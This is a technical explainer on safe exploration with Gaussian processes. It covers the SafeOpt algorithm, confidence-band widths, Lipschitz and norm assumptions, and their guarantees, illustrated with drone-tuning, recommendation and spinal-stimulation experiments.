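# Safe exploration with Gaussian processes and Lyapunov functions

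## What is assumed and what is promised

Safe exploration means learning by experiment when some experiments could do damage, such as crashing a vehicle, hurting a patient or ruining a machine. One family of methods, developed since about 2015, starts from a few experiments known to be safe. It adds a new experiment to this set only after calculating that even a pessimistic forecast of the result is acceptable, and the set grows as data come in. The forecasts come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction. For systems that move, such as robots, related methods do a similar calculation with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease shows that the system is returning to rest. The mathematical guarantees of these methods hold only if the unknown system meets a stated numerical condition on its smoothness.

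In an early test, described in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two numbers in the position controller of a small four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. One number multiplies the distance from the target, and the other multiplies the speed. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and a formula scored the next five seconds of flight. The team could not compute good values from physics because the controller's commands passed through the manufacturer's on-board software, which they had no model of. They started from (−0.4, −0.4), values with which the drone flew badly but stayed stable.

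Engineers have long tuned controllers through expertise and trial and error, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes. Bayesian optimization automates the trials by fitting a model to the results so far and using it to pick the next experiment. But the most informative experiment is often far from anything yet tried. On the drone, a standard version would have begun with (0.1, 0.1), where the model was least certain, and those values make the controller unstable. Berkenkamp and his co-authors instead let the search spread outwards from the starting pair, and in 30 experiments it never tried a setting that fell below their safety limit. This required a rule for when a good result at one setting justifies trying another.

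### Why an untested setting needs an assumption

The unknown safety score of a setting x is f(x), and the safety threshold is h. A setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h, and every setting tried must be safe. In the drone experiment, f was the flight score; other applications have one function to maximize and separate ones to keep above their thresholds. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, distinguish a safety constraint from an ordinary feasibility constraint by the consequences of breaking it. An infeasible setting is merely useless, whereas trying an unsafe one may break the equipment or kill someone. A few failures are acceptable in some applications, but the methods here are designed to avoid any.

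Berkenkamp and his colleagues used a limit on the controller's score as a proxy for harm, without measuring whether the drone would crash. They argued that an unstable controller typically scores much worse if the trial lasts long enough. Any guarantee therefore covers the score, and it protects the drone only to the extent that the score reflects what can go wrong.

Suppose that someone has tested a hundred settings and found all of them safe. For any untested setting, some function matches all hundred results but falls below the safety threshold h there, so the data do not establish that the setting is safe. The same is true after a million tests. A measurement at one setting is evidence about another only if we assume that the function has no sudden drops.

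Smoothness alone is not enough, because no earlier results can show that the first experiment is safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They call the task hopeless without assumptions and begin with a seed set S0 of points known to be safe before learning starts. The certified set S_t contains the points that the algorithm has established as safe by step t, under its assumptions. The seed points must score somewhat above the threshold h. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set h equal to the score of their starting controller, because the algorithm could not then have shown that any neighbour met the threshold.

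### The Gaussian process and its confidence band

A Gaussian process (GP) puts smoothness into numbers. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on the subject, define it as a set of random variables, here one for the function's value at each input, such that the values at any finite group of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) supplies the covariance between the values at two inputs, that is, how strongly one informs the other. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, here with prior variance 1:

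k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. Informally, ℓ is how far one has to move before the function can change much. Berkenkamp and his co-authors used a rougher kernel from the Matérn family, with ℓ = 0.05 for both controller values, so the square they searched, 0.7 on a side, was 14 length scales across.

Suppose that the tests so far gave results y, each the true value plus random noise of variance λ. If the model predicts zero everywhere before it has any data, its prediction at a new input x has

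mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of tested inputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each tested input, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the test results. The tests reduce the variance from its prior value, most of all near the tested inputs.

The results y appear in the first formula, which gives the prediction, but not in the second, which gives the margin of error. An unexpected measurement therefore changes the prediction but does not widen the margin unless someone refits the kernel. If the kernel is wrong, the margin can stay narrow even when measurements fall outside it.

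The confidence band is the interval from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where the band multiplier β sets how many standard deviations the band extends each way. Several older papers, including Sui and colleagues', write this multiplier as √β. Certification uses the lower edge, so the algorithm may treat x as safe if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

The band has to contain the true function at every input and every step at once. A two-standard-deviation band only covers about 95% of cases at a single input chosen in advance, which is much weaker. Berkenkamp and colleagues divided their square into 10,000 settings. Even if the GP describes the function perfectly, the true value at each setting has a 2.3% chance of lying below a two-standard-deviation band, so on average this happens at about 230 settings. The search considers all 10,000 settings when choosing where to go next, and does so again after every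 test.

### One measurement, two length scales

A single measurement is enough to show how much the kernel contributes. Let the noise variance be 0.01, the threshold 0 and β = 2, and suppose that one test gave y = 1. The formulas reduce to

μ = k / 1.01 and σ² = 1 − k² / 1.01

with k the kernel value at the distance in question. At the tested point itself the lower limit is 0.79. Elsewhere it depends on the length scale:

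| Distance from the test | Length scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.43 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.43 | yes |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.84 | no |
| 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.02 | yes |

Doubling the length scale ℓ doubles the radius that one test can certify, from about 0.09 to about 0.18, because the kernel depends on distance and length scale only through their ratio. The point at distance 0.1 therefore becomes certified without another measurement.

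Suppose the function behaves like a draw from the GP with ℓ = 0.2, but the user has entered the longer length scale, 0.4. The algorithm certifies the point at 0.18, where the chance of an unsafe value is about 2% when calculated with ℓ = 0.4. The true chance is about 19%. The band doesn't reflect this error because its width is calculated from the wrong kernel.

Data can expose a bad length scale, but not reliably. Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a GP with length scale 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the length scale at 3 and fitted the remaining parameters. The noise estimate rose to 0.89 because the fit attributed real variation in the function to measurement error. With the length scale fixed at 0.3, the noise estimate fell almost to zero and the margins grew rapidly away from the data. For safety, a length scale that is too short is usually less harmful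 than one that is too long, since the first requires extra experiments while the second can lead to an unsafe point being certified as safe.

### Limits on how wild the function can be

Most safety theorems do not speak of length scales alone. They need a number that limits the function itself, and two such limits recur.

The simpler assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′). It gives its own rule for certifying points as safe, which Kim and colleagues describe as a common ingredient of safe methods. If the lower limit on the function at one point is 0.79 and the safety threshold is 0, every point within a distance of 0.79/L is safe. The radius is 0.16 for L = 5 and 0.08 for L = 10.

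The other limit is the norm bound B. Every kernel has an associated collection of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, build it up from weighted sums of kernel bumps, f = Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Functions that change sharply over less than a length scale need large weights of opposite sign, and their norms are large. B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of the true function. (Sui and colleagues use the same letter for a limit on the squared norm.)

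Without noise, f in the earlier example equals exactly 1 at the tested point. For f to fall to 0 at a distance of 0.1, its norm must be at least 1/√(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value between the two points. This minimum is 2.1 with length scale 0.2 and 4.1 with length scale 0.4. Assuming B = 3 therefore rules out such a fall under the longer length scale but not under the shorter, so a value of B can be interpreted only once the kernel is fixed.

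For the squared-exponential kernel above, a norm of at most B implies a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ. The converse fails because a function with a small Lipschitz constant can still have corners, while this kernel's space contains only infinitely differentiable functions. An engineer may be able to work out L from the physics of a machine, but B has no such everyday meaning, and finding a value for it is difficult.

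### A random draw or one fixed function

So far the GP has had two roles. In the first, it expresses a belief that the function was drawn at random from a distribution described by the kernel. In the second, the function is fixed but unknown, and the GP is a tool for estimating it. The formulas for μ and σ are the same in both cases, but the guarantees differ.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved both kinds of result for an algorithm without safety constraints. When the function is a draw from a known GP, the failure probability δ is an average over both the functions that might have been drawn and the noise. A method can meet that standard and still fail almost surely on some functions, provided the prior makes them rare. When the function is fixed and has bounded norm, the result has to hold for every such function, and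 only the noise is random. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that the SafeOpt family belongs to this second setting. It also suits the drone better, because the owner needs a guarantee for that one drone rather than an average over drones that might have existed.

The fixed-function assumption is that the function's RKHS norm is at most B, and the belief is that the function is a random draw from the GP. Neither implies the other. With the usual kernels on a continuous range of inputs, a draw from the GP is rougher than the functions in the RKHS and has infinite norm with probability one, so a user who takes the belief literally has assumed that no finite B exists. Kanagawa and colleagues review a result that softens this contrast: under suitable conditions, the draws lie in a slightly larger space of the same type. On a finite grid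 with a suitable kernel, every function has a finite norm, as Sui and colleagues observe in a footnote. This removes the contradiction, but a theorem still needs a value for B, and a function that changes sharply between two grid points can have a very large norm.

Kanagawa and colleagues link the two readings by showing that, without noise, the GP's standard deviation σ(x) equals the largest error the prediction can make at x for any function of norm 1. For a function of norm at most B, the error is then at most Bσ(x), so β = B would suffice. Noise adds a second term to β, which depends on how much the experiments can reveal.

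Information gain measures how much a set of tests reveals about the unknown function. For tested points with kernel table K it equals ½ log det(I + K/λ), and γ is the largest value that any t measurements can reach. In the running example, one test yields 2.31 (in natural-log units). A second test 0.1 away brings the total to 3.89 if the length scale is 0.2, but to 3.35 if it is 0.4, because the first test reveals more about nearby points when the function is smoother. Srinivas and colleagues proved that for the squared-exponential kernel, γ grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of t. γ appears in several formulas for β and in the bounds on how many trials an algorithm needs.

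### Safety for a system in motion

Scoring a flight at a chosen setting treats each experiment as a single number, but sometimes we need to know from which states a machine can recover. The region of attraction of a controller is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its resting point. We can find part of this region with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. If V decreases along every motion within one of its level sets {x : V(x) ≤ c}, that level set lies inside the region of attraction. For example, suppose a system's state x changes at the rate −x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and is not 0. Every level set with c below 1 therefore meets the condition, and the system returns to 0 from any start between −1 and 1. If the cubic term is unknown, a GP can learn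 it from data, and we must then certify that V decreases even in the worst case within the GP's confidence band. A small region around the resting point, known in advance to be safe, serves as the seed set.

### The promise

The guarantee of Sui and colleagues is typical for the basic problem of choosing settings. They assume that every seed point is safe, that the function is Lipschitz with the stated constant L and has a norm within the stated bound, and that the noise is bounded and has mean zero given everything that came before. If β is large enough for those assumptions, they guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) ≥ h at every point the algorithm tries.

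The only probabilistic step in this argument is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the band contains the true function at all inputs and all times. When it does, any input whose lower limit is above h also has a true value above h, and the Lipschitz rule extends this guarantee to neighbouring inputs. The algorithm tries only these inputs, so no trial is unsafe. δ is therefore an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe trial during a whole run, however long. The actual probability may be lower, because the band can fail at inputs the algorithm never visits. If someone tunes 100 drones separately with δ = 0.05, the band could still fail in up to five runs on average.

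δ does not include the chance that the assumptions are false. A user who sets δ to one in a million and guesses the length scale has a method whose real risk lies almost entirely in the guess. No choice of δ reduces it.

The theorem also guarantees that, after enough trials, the algorithm finds a setting close to the best one it could have reached from the seed set by certified steps. The algorithm cannot reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe gap, however many experiments the user runs.

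The drone flights did not meet the theorem's conditions, because Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 for convenience instead of deriving it from a norm bound. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of this kind of algorithm made a similar substitution and so lost the theoretical guarantee. The 30 trials without a violation are thus a good result for one drone on one task, but no proven δ applies to them.

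## How SafeOpt certifies and tests new points

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, works on a finite list D of candidate settings, such as the points of a grid. The user supplies the kernel, the band multiplier β, the Lipschitz constant L, the threshold h and the seed set S0. In each round, the algorithm certifies as many points as it can from the results so far, tests one certified point and updates the Gaussian process.

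### One round

A round starts from the confidence band. Let Q_t(x) be its interval at x, computed from all tests before round t. SafeOpt keeps only the part of it that also lies in every earlier interval for the same point:

C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x)

Before any tests, C_0(x) is [h, ∞) at the seed points and the whole real line elsewhere. The lower and upper ends of C_t(x) are low_t(x) and high_t(x), and width_t(x) is the distance between them.

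If the true function lies in every band, it also lies in their intersection, so intersecting the bands does no harm when the assumptions hold. It also ensures that lower limits never fall and upper limits never rise, which the proof needs. But if a band is wrong, SafeOpt may certify a point by mistake and cannot revoke the certificate after seeing more data, because it keeps the highest lower limit it has calculated for each point. An empty intersection does make an error detectable, because it means that some interval has missed the function.

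Next, the algorithm certifies points with the Lipschitz rule introduced earlier:

S_t = { x′ in D : low_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1} }

When this condition holds, SafeOpt uses x to certify x′ as safe. In the first round, the lower limit at each seed is h, which leaves no margin for the function's value to drop away from the seed. S_1 therefore equals S_0, and SafeOpt tests a seed first.

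SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of useful point within S_t. The expanders are

G_t = { x in S_t : high_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in D outside S_t }

This is the certification rule with the upper limit in place of the lower one. If the value at x turned out to be as high as the band permits, x could vouch for somewhere new. The possible maximizers are

M_t = { x in S_t : high_t(x) ≥ the largest low_t of any point in S_t }

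A point outside M_t cannot be the best certified point, because another certified point is better even on a pessimistic estimate. SafeOpt tests the point in G_t ∪ M_t with the largest width, adds the result to the data and begins the next round.

Restricting the search to G_t and M_t saves experiments. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues looked for informative points throughout the safe region because they wanted an accurate model of a whole machine, such as a combustion engine. Someone who only wants the best setting can ignore a mediocre point in the interior, however uncertain its value.

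### Eleven points

This example uses the grid 0, 0.1, ..., 1, the threshold h = 0 and the function f(x) = 0.6 − 2|x − 0.5|. The function peaks at 0.6 when x = 0.5 and falls by 0.2 per grid step on both sides, so the correct Lipschitz constant is 2. The grid points from 0.2 to 0.8 are safe, with 0.2 and 0.8 exactly on the threshold. The points 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 are unsafe.

The seed is 0.5, and tests there have narrowed its interval to [0.5, 0.7]. Four tests that each give 0.6 produce roughly this interval, with a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1 and length scale 0.2, noise variance 0.01 and β = 2. The other intervals in the table come from the same calculation.

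| Point | True value | Interval | 0.5 − 2d | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | [0.50, 0.70] | 0.5 | yes |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | [−0.42, 1.47] | 0.3 | yes |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.2 | [−1.23, 1.95] | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.0 | [−1.70, 2.09] | −0.1 | no |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.2 | [−1.90, 2.06] | −0.3 | no |
| 0 and 1 | −0.4 | [−1.97, 2.02] | −0.5 | no |

SafeOpt certifies the point 0.3 using only the value at the seed and L, even though the lower limit at 0.3 is −1.23. All five certified points are now both expanders and possible maximizers, so the algorithm tests the most uncertain, which is 0.3 or 0.7. Suppose it tests 0.3 and measures 0.2. The interval there shrinks to about [0.0, 0.4], which rules the point out as a maximizer, since the value at 0.5 is at least 0.5. It remains an expander, because a true value of 0.4 would be enough to certify the point 0.2.

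If the user enters L = 4 instead, SafeOpt certifies only the points within 0.125 of the seed, so the certified set is 0.4 to 0.6 and exploration is safe but slow. With L = 1, the radius is 0.5 and SafeOpt certifies the whole grid, including the four unsafe points. It then has no expanders left, every point is a possible maximizer, and the widest intervals are at the two ends. SafeOpt therefore tests 0 or 1 next, where the true value is −0.4. The confidence band contains the function at every point in this example, so the violation comes from L alone.

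### The best point within reach

SafeOpt will not certify 0.2 or 0.8, although both are safe. To certify 0.2 from 0.3, it would need a lower limit on f(0.3) of at least 0.2, which is the true value of f(0.3). The lower limits at 0.4 and 0.5 would also have to equal the true values there. This requires knowing f exactly, but noisy tests always leave a margin of error.

Sui and colleagues build this margin into the goal. If we know f to within ε on a set S, we can extend S to

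R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S }

Repeating this step from the seed set until nothing changes gives the ε-reachable set, R̄_ε(S0). On the grid, this set runs from 0.2 to 0.8 when ε = 0, but only from 0.3 to 0.7 for any positive ε up to 0.2. It shrinks to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for ε between 0.2 and 0.4, and to the seed alone for larger ε. Setting L too high also shrinks the set. If a user doubles the correct constant to L = 4, the set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6 for any positive ε up to 0.2, and no number of tests will add 0.3 or 0.7.

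The algorithm's target is the highest value of f on R̄_ε(S0), which may be well below the global maximum. Suppose the grid continued to the right and f rose to a second, higher peak at x = 2. With a correct L, every point within a certificate's radius is safe, so no certificate can reach across the unsafe stretch that begins just after 0.8. To find the second peak, an algorithm would have to risk evaluating an unsafe point. The same limit applies when each candidate is a complete policy for a robot. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the safe policies may form disconnected regions, and guarantees a near-optimal result only within the part that safe updates can reach.

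### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs the same assumptions as the safety guarantee. With λ again standing for the noise variance, let t* be the smallest whole number for which

t* / (β²γ) ≥ C (|R̄_0(S0)| + 1) / ε², where C = 8 / log(1 + 1/λ)

Here β and γ take their values at trial t*, and |R̄_0(S0)| is the number of points reachable with perfect knowledge. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point SafeOpt tests is safe and, from trial t* on, the certified point with the highest lower limit has a true value within ε of the best value on R̄_ε(S0).

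As argued earlier, if SafeOpt uses x to certify x′ and the confidence band contains f, then x′ is safe, because h ≤ low_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).

Near-optimality takes longer to prove. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) give the proof lemma by lemma in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, for a version with several safety functions. The proof divides a run into stages during which the certified set stays the same. Within a stage, upper limits can only fall and lower limits can only rise, so points can leave G_t and M_t but none can join. The algorithm always tests the remaining point with the widest interval. Because the tests can yield only limited information, n tests within a stage reduce the largest width to at most √(Cβ²γ/n). After about Cβ²γ/ε² tests, every expander and every possible maximizer has an interval no wider than ε.

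Suppose part of the ε-reachable set is still uncertified. Then there is a certified point x′ and an uncertified point x with f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h. The upper limit at x′ is at least f(x′), so x′ is an expander and its interval is no wider than ε. The lower limit at x′ is therefore at least f(x′) − ε, which is enough to certify x. The stage must then end with a larger certified set.

Each new stage adds at least one point to the certified set, and if the band is correct, SafeOpt never certifies a point outside R̄_0(S0). This limits the number of stages and explains the factor |R̄_0(S0)| + 1. In the last stage, SafeOpt has certified the whole ε-reachable set and the possible maximizers all have narrow intervals, so the point with the highest lower limit is nearly the best.

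### Why t* is so large

Halving ε at least quadruples t*. A finer grid also raises t*, because the same region then contains more points. A rougher kernel or a larger norm bound raises it too, through γ and β. Both sides of the condition depend on t*, and a solution exists only if β²γ grows more slowly than the number of trials. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, extend SafeOpt to heavy-tailed noise but state that they have not established the growth rate their version needs. Some noise models would violate this growth requirement.

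On the eleven-point grid, with λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, C is 1.73 and the condition becomes t* ≥ 1,387β²γ. Even with β = 2, far less than the theorem requires, and with γ at its value for a single test, t* must be at least about 12,800.

A direct count shows that 112 tests are always enough. With β fixed at 2, sixteen tests at one point narrow its interval to a width of 0.1, even if tests elsewhere contribute nothing, and SafeOpt can test at most seven points here. The theorem's figure is more than a hundred times larger, partly because the proof allows a full period of learning for every stage without counting what the algorithm learned in the previous one.

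So t* is evidence that the search ends, but a poor guide to how many experiments to plan for. In practice, a user can stop when the widest interval in G_t ∪ M_t falls to ε, and Sui and colleagues show that the recommended point is then within ε of the target. Some stopping rule is necessary because, on the grid, the point 0.3 remains an expander however often the algorithm tests it. Its upper limit can never fall below its true value, which is also 0.2, and the point 0.2 remains uncertified.

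### Why simpler rules fail

GP-UCB, the algorithm without safety constraints that Srinivas and his co-authors analysed, tests the point in D with the highest upper limit μ(x) + βσ(x). This rule favours points with high uncertainty, because a larger σ(x) raises the upper limit, and it ignores the lower limit. On the eleven-point grid, after the seed, it would test 0.2 or 0.8, where the upper limit is 2.09. Both points happen to be just safe, but GP-UCB would have chosen them even if they were far below the threshold.

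An obvious fix, which Sui and colleagues call SAFE-UCB, is to apply the same rule only to certified points. It is as safe as SafeOpt because it samples from the same certified set, but it can stop expanding that set too early. Suppose the point at the edge of the certified set has a true value of 0.3 and an interval of [0.1, 0.5], and that L = 2. Raising its lower limit to 0.2 would certify the next grid point, and a better region may lie beyond. But the upper limit at the peak can never fall below 0.6, so SAFE-UCB always samples the peak or another point whose upper limit is above 0.5, and never returns to the edge. SafeOpt does return, because the edge point is an expander.

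How much this matters depends on whether the safety function is also the function to be maximized. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) tested a standard rule for finding the maximum, restricted to certified points, on 50 random two-dimensional problems. When one function served both purposes, the rule did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the certified set was often also a promising place to look for the maximum. It did very badly when the two functions were independent. A drone tuned for speed under a separate limit on its rotation is closer to this second case.

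### The experiments of 2015

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB and SAFE-UCB on three problems. For the first, they drew 100 random functions from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, on a 50 by 50 grid over the unit square. For each function they used 100 random safe seeds and made 100 tests from each. On average, SafeOpt came closer than SAFE-UCB to the best reachable value, because SAFE-UCB sometimes stopped at a local peak without expanding past a low-scoring edge. GP-UCB found higher values than either, some of them outside the reachable set, but it tested a number of unsafe points in the process.

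These functions matched the model by construction, so the experiment barely tests what happens when the kernel is wrong. It also did not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The team estimated L from the slopes of several random functions, so L may not be an upper limit on the slopes of all 100, and Fiedler and colleagues infer from the paper's description that β was also a heuristic value. The team reported that SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB were very unlikely to test a point below the threshold.

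The second problem used MovieLens-100k, a set of ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The team summarized each film by 20 numbers learned from one group of users and modelled each new user's ratings with a GP that was linear in those numbers. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had already rated, and received the stored rating. One user's seed was *Return of the Jedi*, rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. Over runs of 300 recommendations, GP-UCB made unsafe recommendations much sooner than the other two algorithms, which made them very rarely.

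The third problem came from research on spinal injury. Electrodes implanted in injured rats stimulated the spinal cord, and the researchers recorded muscle activity in the lower limbs. Bad electrode settings can be painful and set back recovery, so the response had to stay above a threshold. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 distinct configurations, each described by four coordinates that gave the positions of the two electrodes. GP-UCB again violated the threshold quickly, while SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

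Both studies replayed stored data, so SafeOpt's choices were never shown to viewers or applied to animals. The replay also made the spinal task easier in one respect, because the team fitted the kernel to the recorded stimulations. An experimenter who starts with a single safe configuration has no such record. In the spinal data, the average responses under SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB were very close, despite the theorem's distinction between them.

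### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

A point can also qualify through its own lower limit, as in the earlier example with a single measurement. Sui and colleagues describe a variant that certifies x′ if either low_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) or low_t(x′) is at least h. This variant is still safe if the band and L are correct, but its bound on the number of trials is worse because the size of the whole grid replaces |R̄_0(S0)| + 1. Setting L to infinity turns off the Lipschitz test.

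In their 2016 paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted this last version for their drone. The certified set is then simply

S_t = S_0 ∪ { x in D : μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h }

with one such condition for each safety function. They argued that a kernel is easier to choose sensibly than a Lipschitz constant, and that a wrong constant makes the search either too timid or unsafe. They also used the current band without intersecting it with earlier ones, so new data can withdraw a certificate. To find expanders without L, the algorithm pretends that a test at x has returned the upper limit there, updates the GP with this imaginary result and counts the newly certified points. Doing this for every candidate in every round can take a lot of computing. The rule is still in use, for example in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026).

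Without L, the length scale has to do all the work. The four tests at 0.5 on the eleven-point grid certify the following points, with β = 2 as before:

| Length scale | Certified by the lower limit alone | Unsafe points among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 only | none |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 | none |
| 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

A length scale that is too long thus has the same effect as a Lipschitz constant that is too small. In the first row, further tests at the seed don't help, because even if the user knew the value there exactly, the lower limit at 0.4 would be −0.41 and the search could never leave 0.5. The Lipschitz rule with L = 2 certified five points from the same data.

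This is why Berkenkamp and colleagues could prove that their version is safe but found it hard to prove that it explores everything within reach. Bottero and colleagues later proved this for their own way of choosing experiments, using a different definition of reach. Their reachable set contains the points that any GP would certify, provided that its band contains the true function and is narrow enough on the points already certified. On a finite grid, their algorithm eventually certifies the whole set. This result is less useful when the set is small, and in the first row of the table the set contains only the seed.

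Fiedler and colleagues keep the Lipschitz rule because they argue that anyone who knows a valid L has extra information and should use it. But it is difficult to find an L that is both valid and small enough to be useful. A norm bound of 3 with length scale 0.2 implies L = 15, and on the grid the seed could then certify nothing more than 0.03 away. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) makes the same objection more generally. It argues that the worst-case constant is typically so large that it prevents expansion, and that it stays fixed, while a GP can adapt to the function's local smoothness. Tokmak and colleagues replace L·d(x, x′) with the norm bound multiplied by a distance computed from the kernel, which removes L as a separate input and keeps the exploration theorem. However, this is hardly less strict for neighbouring points. With the same norm bound and length scale, it allows for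 a fall of 1.45 over one grid step, compared with 1.5 for L = 15.

Some implementations certify points using only the confidence band but still use L to identify the expanders. A wrong value of L then slows the search without making it less safe. When Bottero and colleagues ran this form of SafeOpt with L = 0.01 and L = 1, violations were equally rare. On a test function that passed close to the threshold before rising to its best value, setting L too low or too high made the algorithm take longer to get past the region near the threshold.

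## How wide the confidence band must be

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the confidence band contains the true function, and the examples so far set the band multiplier β to 2. The first formula for β that came with a proof can require several hundred standard deviations. Later formulas reduce this to about five in the same case. Most implementations use 2, 3 or 4.

### Every setting in every round

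A confidence band can look accurate on average and still fail at a few settings. SafeOpt certifies settings as safe when their lower limits are high enough, including any whose limits are too high by mistake, and one such mistake can lead to an unsafe test. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the GP's standard deviation describes one input at a time, so it cannot rule out these mistakes by itself.

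If the function really were a random draw from the GP, we could set the width of the band by counting the lower limits that must hold. The drone search had 10,000 settings and 30 rounds, so there were 300,000 lower limits. The chance of any error stays below 5% if each limit has a one in six million chance of being wrong, which corresponds to 5.1 standard deviations rather than two.

For a fixed function, the proof is difficult because the algorithm's choices depend on past noise. Suppose each measurement is off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. An experimenter tests a setting once, stops if the result is the higher of the two possible values, and otherwise tests once more. Each measurement is unbiased, but the experimenter's average is too high by 0.025 in expectation. SafeOpt also uses past results to choose where to test, so a proof has to cover any pattern of choices.

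### One limit on the noise

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, split the prediction error into a part due to the function and a part due to the noise. If ε lists the noise values in all tests so far, then

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) · (‖f‖ + N/√λ), where N = √(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε)

Here ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm, which is at most B. N measures how far the noise could have shifted the prediction. N does not depend on the input x, so a single bound on N covers every input at once.

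The limit must also hold in every round. For this, the proof uses a quantity that behaves like a gambler's wealth in a game with no advantage to the player:

W = exp(N²/2R²) / √det(I + K/λ)

The number R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Noise with mean zero that always lies between −R and R qualifies. W starts at 1, and no way of choosing the tests can make it grow on average. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, W therefore stays below 1/δ in all rounds, and solving for N gives

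β = B + (R/√λ) · √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ))

Fiedler and colleagues derive this determinant bound from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. They say that machine-learning researchers have seldom used it and that Whitehouse and colleagues recently rediscovered it. The log-determinant is twice the information gain of the tests actually made, so a computer can evaluate it after each round. The user must supply B, R and δ.

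### From 472 standard deviations to five

The determinant bound is older than most safe-exploration algorithms, but their theory did not initially use it. Sui and colleagues took their β from Srinivas and colleagues, whose formula uses the information gain γ. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the formula greatly in 2017 but kept γ. It is hard to get a number for γ because it is a maximum over all possible sets of tests, and the literature mostly gives its rate of growth. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe then replaced γ with a determinant computed from the data.

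| Formula | β | Nominal noise variance λ |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | √(2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ)) | square of the largest possible noise |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))) | at least 1 |
| Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (corrected), with m = max(1, λ) | B + (R/√λ)√(log det((m/λ)K + mI) + 2 log(1/δ)) | any positive value |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | B + (R/√λ)√(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)) | any positive value |

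The nominal noise variance λ is the value the user enters into the GP formulas, and it need not equal the true noise variance. The last two rows agree when λ is at most 1, and the determinant bound is narrower when λ is above 1.

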